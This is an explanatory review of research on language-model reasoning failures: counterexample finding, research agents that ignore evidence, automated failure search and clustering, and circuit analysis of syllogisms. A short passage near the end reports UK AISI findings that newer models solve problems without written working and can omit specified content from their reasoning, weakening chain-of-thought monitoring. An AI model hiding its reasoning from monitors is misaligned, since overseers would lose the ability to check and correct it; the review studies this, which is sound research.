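Strong models again invented patterns in the games they lost. In 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failures, at least one of its guesses was about the words themselves, such as "all items start with the letter a". Any three words can share many accidental spelling patterns, so testing cases that could disprove a guess is not enough if the guesses are of the wrong kind.

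### Finding inputs that break a program

Computer programs offer an exact way to test whether a model can find counterexamples. Suppose a program meant to return the largest number in a list starts with 0 and replaces it with any larger number in the list. This works on every list that contains a positive number, but for "−3, −1" it returns 0 instead of −1. That list is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the faulty program alongside a correct one.

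In early 2025, models were bad at testing conclusions against evidence. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 incorrect programs from programming competitions, each of which human experts had shown to fail on some input. The best models found a failing input for fewer than 10% of the programs, even when they could run code. Yet OpenAI's o3-mini had a competition rating that implied it could solve nearly half of the problems from scratch. Showing the models a correct program did not raise their success rate to that level.

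Current models seem to have no published results on those 324 programs, but scores on related tests from 2026 are much higher. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave models tools for running programs and generating large inputs. DeepSeek V3.2 found inputs that made 64.8% of the faulty programs fail, and GPT-5-Mini did so for 51.4%. DeepSeek's score fell to 23.8% with reasoning off. In *VIBEPASS* (2026), models that were told a program had a bug wrote a test that exposed it 61.3% of the time on average.

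These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Shi and colleagues chose programs that had passed a weaker set of tests, and they also counted inputs that made a program crash, run too slowly or use too much memory. The 2025 test counted an input only if it made the program give a wrong output. Models have probably improved a great deal, but we won't know how much until someone runs new models on the old programs.

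Models can also make good use of counterexamples that others provide. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote text-search patterns from 30 descriptions. Its first attempts passed about 71% of the hidden checks on average. After it was given examples that its patterns got wrong, it corrected most of the patterns within a few turns, although some of the corrected ones failed on harder cases.

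### Research agents that ignore evidence

In real research, the evidence is less clear than a "yes" or a wrong output, and a model may need many steps to gather it. Agents are language models connected to tools that might run a simulation or operate a microscope. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 scientific reasoning tasks.

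The figure comes from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as setting up a simulation, while others required forming and testing hypotheses. In one of the hypothesis tasks, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a solution by adding chemicals, heating it and observing the results.

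Ríos-García and colleagues studied how the agents reasoned by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the runs. These steps included stating a hypothesis, testing it, receiving evidence and updating a belief. Claude also marked how the steps depended on one another. On 25 runs that experts also labelled, Claude agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

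In 53% of the runs, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it. In 71%, it never updated a belief. In 26%, it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it, and in only 7%, it used several independent tests to check one hypothesis.

These percentages are easy to misread because they count runs, not pieces of evidence. An agent that receives ten results and has an 11% chance of ignoring each one will ignore at least one in about 69% of its runs (1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). An agent whose first hypothesis is right may also never encounter evidence that refutes it, so the 26% would be more informative as a share of the runs in which the evidence contradicted a hypothesis.

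The rate of ignored evidence was also lower in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), where evidence matters more, than in tasks that mainly required following a procedure (82%). But 60% is still high, and the agents were unreliable on the harder tasks. When they attempted the same ion identification or molecular structure task four to six times, the probability that every attempt would succeed fell below 5%.

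Agents built on GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, have been given this test, so Science News is not quite right in reporting that no agents built on reasoning models have. Newer and stronger reasoning models have no published results on it.

### When the data contradict what a model has learned

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), Zhang and Li tested newer agents by changing the evidence. They took 18 questions about datasets of individual cells, such as which gene identifies a certain type of cell. For each question, they made one version of the data with the crucial evidence removed and another with the evidence reversed so that it supported a different answer. They confirmed every edit with a statistical check.

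Agents using Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data, so a correct answer was only a weak sign that they had used the evidence. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of the runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

With the evidence removed, the agents stated in 35% of the runs that the data could not settle the question, but in most of those runs they still gave the original answer. This was partly because the answer options did not include insufficient data. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data, and the agent noticed that it was missing but chose it because it was the only option left. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" cut the rate of original answers by more than half.

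If a data file contradicts well-established biology, a scientist may reasonably suspect that the file is mislabelled and keep the original answer. But most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The agents now followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could clearly analyse the data, but what they had learned about the genes in training had often overridden the result. This resembles models' tendency to accept syllogisms with believable conclusions, except that here the stronger models were no less affected. With the real gene names, Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the three models, followed the reversed evidence most often (72%, compared with 59% for Opus 5.5 and 52% for Sonnet 5).

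The usual ways of grading agents would not reveal this problem. If a benchmark still uses the original answer key, an agent that ignores the reversed data gets full marks and an agent that follows the data gets none. Language model judges made the same mistake when they had the original answer key, even though they could see the agent's analysis.

Each of these runs started afresh with a single version of the data, so the agents never had to abandon a conclusion reached earlier in the run. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) provides some evidence that agents can do so. Agents that only planned their work always moved from a hypothesis to a test, but they never explicitly stated a belief and updated it. When a new protocol had them record how strongly they believed each hypothesis and revise that figure as results came in, they came to accept hypotheses they had doubted and to doubt ones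 they had favoured. Both kinds of change occurred in every task.

Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software around a model made little difference to its performance, and concluded that better reasoning would require changes in training. But they compared only two general-purpose designs, one that prompts the model to reason in writing between actions and one that just passes its requests to the tools. A design that requires an agent to update its beliefs might make more difference, and testing it on the same eight domains would show whether it also leads to more correct answers.

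## How are unknown failure patterns discovered automatically?

For most of the tests described so far, researchers took a pattern they suspected models would get wrong, from a logic textbook or a theory of human error, and wrote questions to check. These tests can't find a failure pattern that nobody has thought of. To find one, a program has to search a vast range of possible questions for ones that a model gets wrong, and then work out what those questions have in common.

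### Searching where the model fails

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that automates both steps. The program starts with questions that the model under study got wrong on an existing test. A second language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, then writes new questions in one of two ways. In a broad search, the program groups the questions tried so far by similarity, shows GPT-5.2 a typical question from each group, and asks for one on a different topic. In a local search, GPT-5.2 makes a small change to one question, such as replacing a name or a property, to test whether the model under study fails again.

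The budget was only 100 new questions per starting test, so the program has to choose carefully where to look next. It arranges the questions in a tree, where each new question branches off from the one it came from. Each branch gets a score:

score = failures / tries + β √(ln(parent's tries) / tries)

Here "tries" is the number of new questions that came from the branch, and "failures" is the number the model got wrong. The first term is high for branches where the model often fails, the second is high for branches the program has rarely tried, and the weight β sets the balance between them. At each fork the program follows the branch with the highest score, and it uses the same rule to choose between broad and local search.

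Suppose the parent has had 20 tries and β is 1. A branch with 5 failures in 10 tries scores 0.5 + √(3.00/10) ≈ 1.05. A branch with no failures in 2 tries scores 0 + √(3.00/2) ≈ 1.22, so the program tries the second branch next. If the model answers that question correctly too, the second branch's score drops to √(3.04/3) ≈ 1.01. The first branch still scores about 1.05, so the program goes back to it.

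This kind of search can amplify mistakes in the questions. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will seem to fail, and the program will write more questions like that one. ProbeLLM therefore uses only questions that are supposed to have a definite answer. GPT-5.2 works out and checks the reference answers, for which it can run Python code or search the web, and judges whether the tested model's answer matches.

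Five people audited a sample of the results. They agreed with all of GPT-5.2's verdicts and judged 93.6% of the reference answers to be correct. Errors in the reference answers could substantially inflate the recorded failure rates of strong models. For example, GPT-5.2 failed on 29% of the questions when it was the model being tested. If 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong and GPT-5.2 answered all of those questions correctly, more than a fifth of its recorded failures would actually be correct answers.

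The results also depend on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 failed on 32% of the questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and 46% of those that Llama 3.3 70B wrote. The other three models also did worse on Llama's questions. Llama is the weaker of the two question writers, so this result conflicts with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger writers expose more failures. Llama may have produced more wrong reference answers, but its questions were not audited separately.

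### Grouping failures by how the model erred

ProbeLLM groups similar failures because a developer can't tell what to fix from a list of 200 cases. Sorting the cases by topic helps only a little, since two wrong answers about chemistry may have nothing else in common. ProbeLLM therefore has GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer. Another model converts the question and this description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then picks out the dense groups and leaves the remaining failures ungrouped.

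A language model describes each group of failures after seeing a few typical ones from the group's centre and some from its edge. Each failure from the edge is paired with the most similar question that the model under study answered correctly. Suppose the model under study miscounts the days between two dates whenever the period includes 29 February. A nearly identical question about an ordinary year, answered correctly, shows that the problem is with leap years, whereas the failures alone could suggest that the model is bad at dates in general.

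One pattern ProbeLLM found concerns database design. Asked for a library database that stores each fact only once, a model created a separate table of authors but also kept an author field in the table of books, so anyone correcting an author's name would have to do it in two places. The model had produced a familiar layout without checking it against the requirement.

ProbeLLM found more groups of failures than existing tests did: 19 compared with 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 10 compared with 4 for DeepSeek V3.2. But the share of failures that didn't fit into any group ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 37%, compared with 61% for AutoDetect, an earlier method.

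The evidence that the groups are real is mixed. When people saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. But they may often have recognised it by its topic, which would not show that the other four shared a kind of error. Huang and colleagues also repeated the clustering with different settings. When at least one setting grouped two failures together, an average of 55% to 82% of the settings did so, depending on the model.

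*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks by which models fail on them, regardless of topic. It sorted 1,253 hard tasks into 25 groups. The groups were not well separated, scoring 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a comparison with shuffled data showed that chance alone would not produce them.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find the first major error in each of about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models, and sorted the errors into 17 categories. On three tests known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, and many of these were miscalculations, miscounts or missing parts of an answer. A wrong answer to a reasoning question is therefore weak evidence of a bad inference. The categories still need better support. In the main check of their accuracy, a second language model preferred the assigned category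 to a randomly chosen one 92% of the time, but that test is fairly easy to pass.

### Why a search exaggerates the error rate

The twelve models in the main ProbeLLM experiment failed on between 31% and 90% of the questions, depending on the model and the starting test. Users would not see these error rates, because the program deliberately concentrates its testing where a model has already failed.

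Suppose that 95% of users' questions are easy and a model gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 5% are hard and it gets 60% of them wrong. Its error rate in ordinary use is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 4%. If a search draws half its questions from each group, the measured error rate will be 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.60, or about 30%.

We can correct the second figure if we know how common each kind of question is. Hard questions make up 5% of ordinary use but 50% of the search, so each failure on a hard question should count as 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 of a failure, and each failure on an easy one as 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. The corrected rate is 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.9, which is again about 4%. Statisticians call this importance sampling. ProbeLLM can't use it, because nobody knows how often people would ask the questions that GPT-5.2 makes up.

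Failure rates are also hard to compare between models, because each model faced questions chosen for its own weaknesses. The rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of groups fell from 16 to 5. The newer model is surely more reliable, but the two rates come from different tests.

### Keeping the problem and changing the numbers

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by searching a much smaller space. They write a problem as a template with blanks for the numbers or names, fill in the blanks in many ways, and see which versions the model gets wrong. A formula gives the correct answer to every version, and they know how often each version should appear.

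*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a problem about a girl called Alice. The question is how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters she has. The answer is always one more than her number of sisters, because Alice is his sister too.

GPT-4 averaged 48% accuracy on this problem. It got one of the four versions right almost every time and another almost never, although the versions differed only in their numbers. The accuracy of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o also varied greatly between versions.

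To find out why, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and changed the question. One version asked how many girls there were, which requires adding Alice to her sisters, as the original does. The large differences mostly disappeared, so the models could read the numbers and add them, but they couldn't reliably work out that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

Reasoning models did better, but the accuracy of many still varied. On a similar problem about friends, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time overall. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output was right only 0.3% of the time, even though it scored 94% on a well-known competition mathematics test. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly. Newer models have replaced all of these.

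Training on the test questions can hide the weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered nearly all versions of the original problem correctly but did badly on a new one that mentions both Alice and her brother Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that its training data included the original problem. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on that problem, they got a similar result: the model did well on most versions of it and poorly on the new one. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out only a month after the original problem did, which left little time for the problem to get into its training data.

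Nezhurina and colleagues used four to six versions of each problem, which was enough to show that the numbers mattered but not which numbers caused failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made about 100,000 versions of each of nine school arithmetic problems. They ran each version many times and counted it as a failure only if the model's most common answer was wrong, which excludes occasional errors. Failures were often concentrated on a single value of a single blank. The table shows the clearest case for each model.

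| Model | Problem | Value in most failures | Share of failures | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Mixing sugar and water | 1 cup of water in the ratio | 86% | Converts the cup into teaspoons |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | Counting blue golf balls | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 82% | Gives 2/7 of 84 as 12, not 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A problem about fruit | An area of 35 | 81% | Multiplies 35 by 43 incorrectly |

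The first mistake is the closest to a bad inference, and the other two are arithmetic errors. In the first problem, the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water is 15 to 1, and the total number of teaspoons and cups is 736. The sugar is therefore 15/16 of the total, or 690 teaspoons. Qwen unnecessarily treated the "1 cup" as a quantity to convert into teaspoons and answered 360.

Concentrated failures make a rare error much cheaper to measure. If a model fails once in 100,000 questions, estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its size takes about 10 million randomly chosen questions. Kim and colleagues instead used the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

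1. Fill in the blanks at random and run the model.
2. Find the values that occur most often in the failures, and make them more likely in the next round.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds, always keeping some purely random choices so that no version becomes impossible.
4. Correct the resulting failure rate by importance sampling.

In the best case, this gave an equally precise estimate with 156 times fewer questions. With the most runs per question and 10% random choices, the median saving across the 17 combinations of model and problem was a factor of about 4.6. The second-highest saving was a factor of 17, and one combination had no saving. The method saves little when failures are spread out. All three models were fairly small, so it isn't clear how concentrated the failures of the strongest models are.

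Errors can cluster in other kinds of output too. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), three simple filters caught 51.7% of the errors that a small Qwen model made in a language used inside compilers. One of them, which only looked for three commands that don't exist, matched 35% of the errors. The full set of 20 filters missed about a quarter.

Searches can also miss occasional failures. A model that gets a question wrong 5% of the time has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of getting it right five times in a row. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a method for choosing which questions to run more often. The method runs each question five times, then uses the results on similar questions to predict where more runs would expose a failure. An automatic judge labels the failures, and people agreed with only 81% of those it reported.

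### Adding and removing a suspected cause

Even when most of a model's failures share a feature, that feature may not cause them. To test this, a researcher can add the feature to problems the model solved, remove it from problems the model failed, and work out the new correct answers. If the feature is the cause, adding it should produce failures and removing it should prevent them. In the sugar problem, for example, the researcher could change "2 cups" to "1 cup" in solved versions and "1 cup" to "2 cups" in failed ones.

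*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) automated this procedure. A language model compares wrong solutions with reference solutions and proposes failure patterns for a group of similar problems. The program then adds and removes five of these patterns in various combinations and calculates each one's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much it contributes to the result.

For example, a model might be right 90% of the time when neither of two candidate patterns, A and B, is present, 60% with A alone, 80% with B alone and 40% with both. Adding A lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points when B is absent and 40 when B is present, an average of 35. Adding B lowers it by 10 points when A is absent and 20 when A is present, an average of 15. The two averages add up to the full 50-point drop from 90% to 40%. Five patterns give 32 combinations, and each additional pattern doubles that number.

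Yang applied this to six groups of problems in mathematics, logic and code. The highest value was 0.37, for calculating areas in school mathematics. In logic, the value for overlooking a constraint was 0.25.

Both examples show a difficulty with the method. Calculating an area is a task, not an error, and adding it would make most problems harder for anyone. In the second pattern, an experimenter can add only the constraint to a problem, because overlooking it is something the model does. A high value may therefore show only that a feature makes problems harder. A fairer test would compare the feature with an equally demanding addition that the model is not suspected of mishandling.

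The method found the same patterns more consistently than it ranked them. Yang repeated the analysis on random samples of 5 to 40 problems, and the overlap between the lists of patterns averaged 0.59 or more. On this scale, identical lists score 1, and two lists of five that share four patterns score 0.67. The rankings agreed less well, and in all six groups they agreed less with samples of 40 problems than with samples of 20. More data should normally make rankings more stable, so the order of importance is not yet reliable.

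When a program proposes many patterns, some will pass a test by luck. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) limits the expected share of these false discoveries when comparing a model before and after a change, but its method can still miss rare failures.

### Do discovered patterns help people?

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people automatically generated descriptions of GPT-3.5 Turbo's strengths and weaknesses, but this did not make them any more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help. If failure patterns are real and easy to describe, people should be able to learn them and avoid relying on a model where it is weak. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why the teaching had not helped in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

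They first asked whether there were any patterns worth teaching, and used two measures for each group of questions:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all of the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A useful pattern covers a fairly large share of a model's errors and has a fairly high error rate among the questions it includes. "Hard problems" might cover most of the errors but would also include many questions the model gets right. Stringham and colleagues required an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three.

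Such groups did exist. In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. The other 88.8% of its errors were in skills where it was usually right, so warnings about whole skills would do little for users of the stronger model. (Stringham and colleagues left out one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier. Unless the answer key was at fault, it would have been the clearest failure pattern of all.)

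They then tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover these known patterns. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each known pattern matched the closest generated description. The researchers judged that descriptions scoring 4 were usually detailed enough to teach, while those scoring 3 often left out something essential. On the school mathematics problems, none of the methods averaged 4 for any model. The method from the 2023 study never averaged more than 3.25 on any set of questions. Showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better than that method.

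Two methods averaged more than 4 on a set of more general mathematics questions. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had a high error ratio in all five subjects there, so a method could score well just by describing what the questions were about. Extra patterns also don't affect the ratings, so a method could list ten false patterns alongside a true one without losing marks.

Finally, Stringham and colleagues repeated the teaching experiment with 20 people, this time measuring how well participants judged whether to rely on the model, without requiring them to answer the questions. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 did better. The descriptions came from the 2023 study, so even imperfect ones seem to have been useful.

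The effect of the teaching varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. People seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. No group saw the questions twice without any teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The 2023 study may have found no gain in accuracy because knowing that a model is likely to be wrong doesn't give a person the right answer. Developers can make better use of the patterns because they can change the model. Huang and colleagues trained two models on failures that ProbeLLM had found, mixed with questions the models had got right. Both models improved on a separate set of error-prone questions and did about as well as before on general tests. However, the models had failed on most of those error-prone questions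 before training, so a few of the answers might have improved on a second attempt without any training.

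## Where inside a model's reasoning does a bad inference arise?

Searching for failures shows which questions a model gets wrong, but not which step caused the error. A model may go wrong near the start of its chain of thought and reason soundly from there, or it may waver between several answers until the end. Part of the inference may never appear in writing. Researchers therefore study token probabilities and the activity of the model's internal components.

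### Committing early and staying uncertain

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities to separate two kinds of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early and follows it to the end. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on a path, and signs of doubt build up throughout the chain of thought.

The difference matters for majority voting, a common way to catch errors by asking a model the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The right answer will usually win a vote over 15 runs, and the user can see from the low agreement between runs that the model is unsure. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, that answer will win with high agreement, which gives the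 user more reason to trust it.

To measure doubt, Thoria and colleagues use signals such as entropy, which describes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability, 1 bit when two tokens split it equally, and about 0.47 bits when they split it 0.9 to 0.1.

They calculate the average and maximum of five such signals over the first 128 tokens of a chain of thought, then over longer stretches of up to 2,048 tokens, and finally over the whole chain. For each stretch, a simple statistical model uses the ten resulting numbers to predict which answers are wrong. The predictions score close to 1 if the failures rank at the top, and about equal to the failure rate if the ranking is random.

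Thoria and colleagues call a model's failures "committed" if the score peaks at an early stretch of the chain and then falls, and they call that peak the "commitment point". If the whole chain gives the best score, they call the failures "persistent uncertainty". The labels describe a model's failures on a test as a whole, not individual answers. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, showed persistent uncertainty on school mathematics and committed failure on competition mathematics.

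### Was the result built into the sorting?

Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and test. An early stretch of the chain did better than the whole chain in all 14 committed cases, and the whole chain did better in 6 of the 9 persistent ones. If each prediction had a 50% chance of holding, the probability of at least 20 holding would be about 0.0002.

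The cases did not each have an even chance of going against the prediction, however, because the same curves had been used to sort them into groups. A case counted as committed only if an early stretch beat the whole chain with at least 80% confidence when the data were resampled, so none of the 14 committed cases could have gone against the prediction. The other 9 had no clear early peak, so most of them were bound to favour the whole chain. The three exceptions were within 0.003 of zero.

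Picking the best of several early stretches also favours them over the whole chain. If the scores for the six stretches and the whole chain differed only by chance, and each of the seven was equally likely to be the highest, some early stretch would score higher than the whole chain six times out of seven.

The 20 of 23 result is therefore very weak evidence for two kinds of failure. The effect is also modest, with an average advantage of 0.013 for the early stretch across the pooled cases. The best evidence comes from Gemma 4 31B on coding problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition mathematics, where the advantage was statistically distinguishable from zero. A fairer test would use half the questions to label each case and choose the stretch, then check the prediction on the other half.

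Researchers can also test the labels by checking whether they predict something that wasn't used to assign them. Thoria and colleagues did this on a small scale by collecting 15 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from three models. Gemma 4 31B was labeled "committed" on this test, so agreement between its answers should have predicted its failures poorly. But for all three models, agreement predicted failures much better (a score of about 0.78) than token probabilities did (about 0.42).

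Combining the two signals raised the score by 0.026 for Gemma, and by 0.035 and 0.045 for two Qwen models labelled "persistent", though none of the three gains was statistically clear. If voting could not detect Gemma's errors, Gemma should have gained the most, but it gained the least. Gemma failed on 43 questions when it answered once and on only 20 after voting, so voting could correct roughly half of its errors.

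A likely explanation is that a model can commit early in every run but to a different path each time. Voting would then work well, because it misses only errors that repeat across runs, and early commitment in one run doesn't imply that the model will repeat the error in others.

The experiments also barely test logical inference. Thoria and colleagues tried questions from a law school admissions test, which were closer to the patterns in this report than their other tests, but excluded them all because the failure rates were too extreme or the signals too weak for the method.

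### Finding the first wrong step

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the step where reasoning goes wrong, which sorting whole tests into two groups does not show. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, solve competition mathematics problems, and split each chain of thought at its blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro then marked each piece as valid or invalid, with human checks.

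More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the reasoning chain. In 43.5% of the failed chains, only one piece was invalid. The model usually went on reasoning coherently from its mistake. The failed chains were much longer than the successful ones.

If an error's position is given as a fraction of the solution's total length, the extra length makes the error look earlier than it was. A mistake in the 20th paragraph of a solution that would normally take 40 comes halfway through, but if the model then flounders until the 100th paragraph, the same mistake comes only 20% of the way through. Counting paragraphs from the start, or comparing with the length of a correct solution to the same problem, would avoid this distortion.

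Zhu and colleagues also restarted the model from the last valid piece before each error. In more than 20% of the failed chains, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer, so the model was evidently able to solve those problems but had made a mistake. The other failures are harder to interpret because the model may have lacked the ability or just needed more attempts.

Entropy rose sharply where the errors began. *EDIS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose wrong solutions had 1.7 to 3.6 times as many entropy spikes as its correct ones. When entropy is unusually high at the start of a new step, Zhu and colleagues' program generates three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. Across eight tests, this raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 51.3% to 59.8%.

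Much of that gain depended on another part of the program, which makes the model stop and answer if it writes "Wait" when its token budget is nearly used up. Without this part, accuracy was 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the unaided model. So the improvement is weak evidence that the early spikes mark the cause of the errors, although removing any one of the three continuations also lowered accuracy.

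A stable inference habit would be especially hard to find with entropy. A model that always accepts affirming the consequent may write the bad step as confidently as a good one, with no spike in entropy. The steering program would even favour such a step, since it keeps the most confident continuation.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought can also omit what produced the answer. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

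AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

Santano (2026) points out in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* that a model can write a coherent justification that had no influence on its answer, so checking that the reasoning fits the answer doesn't show that the reasoning produced it. A mismatch is more informative than a match. Santano found mismatches in 0% to 26% of transcripts, depending on the model and the test. The highest rate was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reveals only a summary of its reasoning, so some of those mismatches may come from the summary.

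### Copying activity between two syllogisms

Researchers look at a model's components to find steps that it doesn't write down. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and artificial neurons transform the information at each token separately. Activation patching tests which of these components matter for a particular answer by copying their activity from one run of the model into another.

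In Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, the method works on syllogisms. (This is a different Kim from the one who studied failures on school arithmetic.) With letters in place of ordinary nouns, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and record the activity of every component. The expected next word is "C".
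2. Run it on "All A are B. All Q are C. Therefore, all A are". The premises no longer connect A with C, so "C" would be a mistake.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activity of one component with its activity from the first run.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves back towards "C".

The measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "C" to the probability of "B". Suppose it is 2 for the first prompt, meaning that "C" is about seven times as probable as "B", and −1 for the second. If copying one attention head's activity from the first prompt to the second raises the measure from −1 to 0.5, the copying has restored half of the difference. Copying the activity of a head that has no role in the behaviour will leave the measure at about −1.

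Kim and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Medium, a base model from 2019 with 345 million parameters. Some attention heads in the earlier layers push the model towards "B", because "all A are" was followed by "B" in the first premise. Other heads detect that "B" occurs in both premises. A head in layer 11 then suppresses the repeated term, and later heads move "C", the correct answer, to the end of the prompt, where it replaces "B" as the model's preferred answer.

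The experiment counts "B" as the wrong answer, but "all A are B" follows from the premises because it is one of them. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 Medium avoids repeating a premise, which would not be a bad inference.

The circuit also looks a lot like one that has nothing to do with logic. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes how a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". The model finds the names, suppresses the one that occurs twice, and outputs "Mary".

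A rule like "drop the repeated term and give the other one" would produce a fallacy from the premises "All A are B" and "All C are B". It would drop "B" and conclude that all A are C, which doesn't follow, since all cats and all dogs are animals but no cat is a dog. Testing the same circuit on invalid arguments like this one would show whether it is sensitive to logic or only to repetition.

### Is the circuit sufficient and necessary?

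Patching suggests which components belong to a circuit, but the whole set must then pass two tests. The circuit is sufficient if the model still performs normally with every other component switched off, and necessary if performance drops when only the circuit is switched off. Researchers usually switch off a component by replacing its activity with its average over many prompts, which removes the details of the current prompt but keeps what the prompts have in common.

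The circuit in GPT-2 Medium passed both tests on syllogisms with letters. It also passed when Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, or "All … are" with "Each … is". They then tested it on the 15 syllogism forms that are valid whatever the terms refer to. The table shows some of the results. Accuracy is how often the model gave the intended term a higher probability than the shared term.

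| Form of the argument | Accuracy | Circuit necessary? | Circuit sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datisi ("all", "some", so "some") | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| Barbara ("all", "all", so "all") | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| Celarent ("no", "all", so "no") | 59% | Yes | No |
| Darii ("all", "some", so "some") | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| Bocardo ("some not", "all", so "some not") | 22% | Yes | No |
| Camestres ("all", "no", so "no") | 4% | No | No |

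Kim and colleagues conclude that the circuit is necessary and sufficient wherever the model is at least 60% accurate. Only four forms, all affirmative, reach that level. The circuit was not sufficient for any form with "no" or "not", including Celarent, on which the model's accuracy was just below 60%.

The 4% for Camestres is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the model's errors must be systematic. One of the premises has the form "No A are B", and the model has to complete "Therefore, no A are". Repeating that premise would give "B", which counts as wrong. The circuit suppresses this kind of repetition in affirmative arguments, but the model may have failed to suppress it here.

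For arguments in ordinary words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true. The circuit alone did not restore the model's performance on "All pilots are people; all people are blond; therefore, all pilots are", so other components must also have been involved.

Kim and colleagues changed only the subject of the argument, such as "pilots", which should not affect whether "blond" or "people" is the better completion. When the arguments used letters instead of words, the change had no effect on average. When they used ordinary words, it roughly halved the odds of the right answer, although the effect varied greatly from one argument to another.

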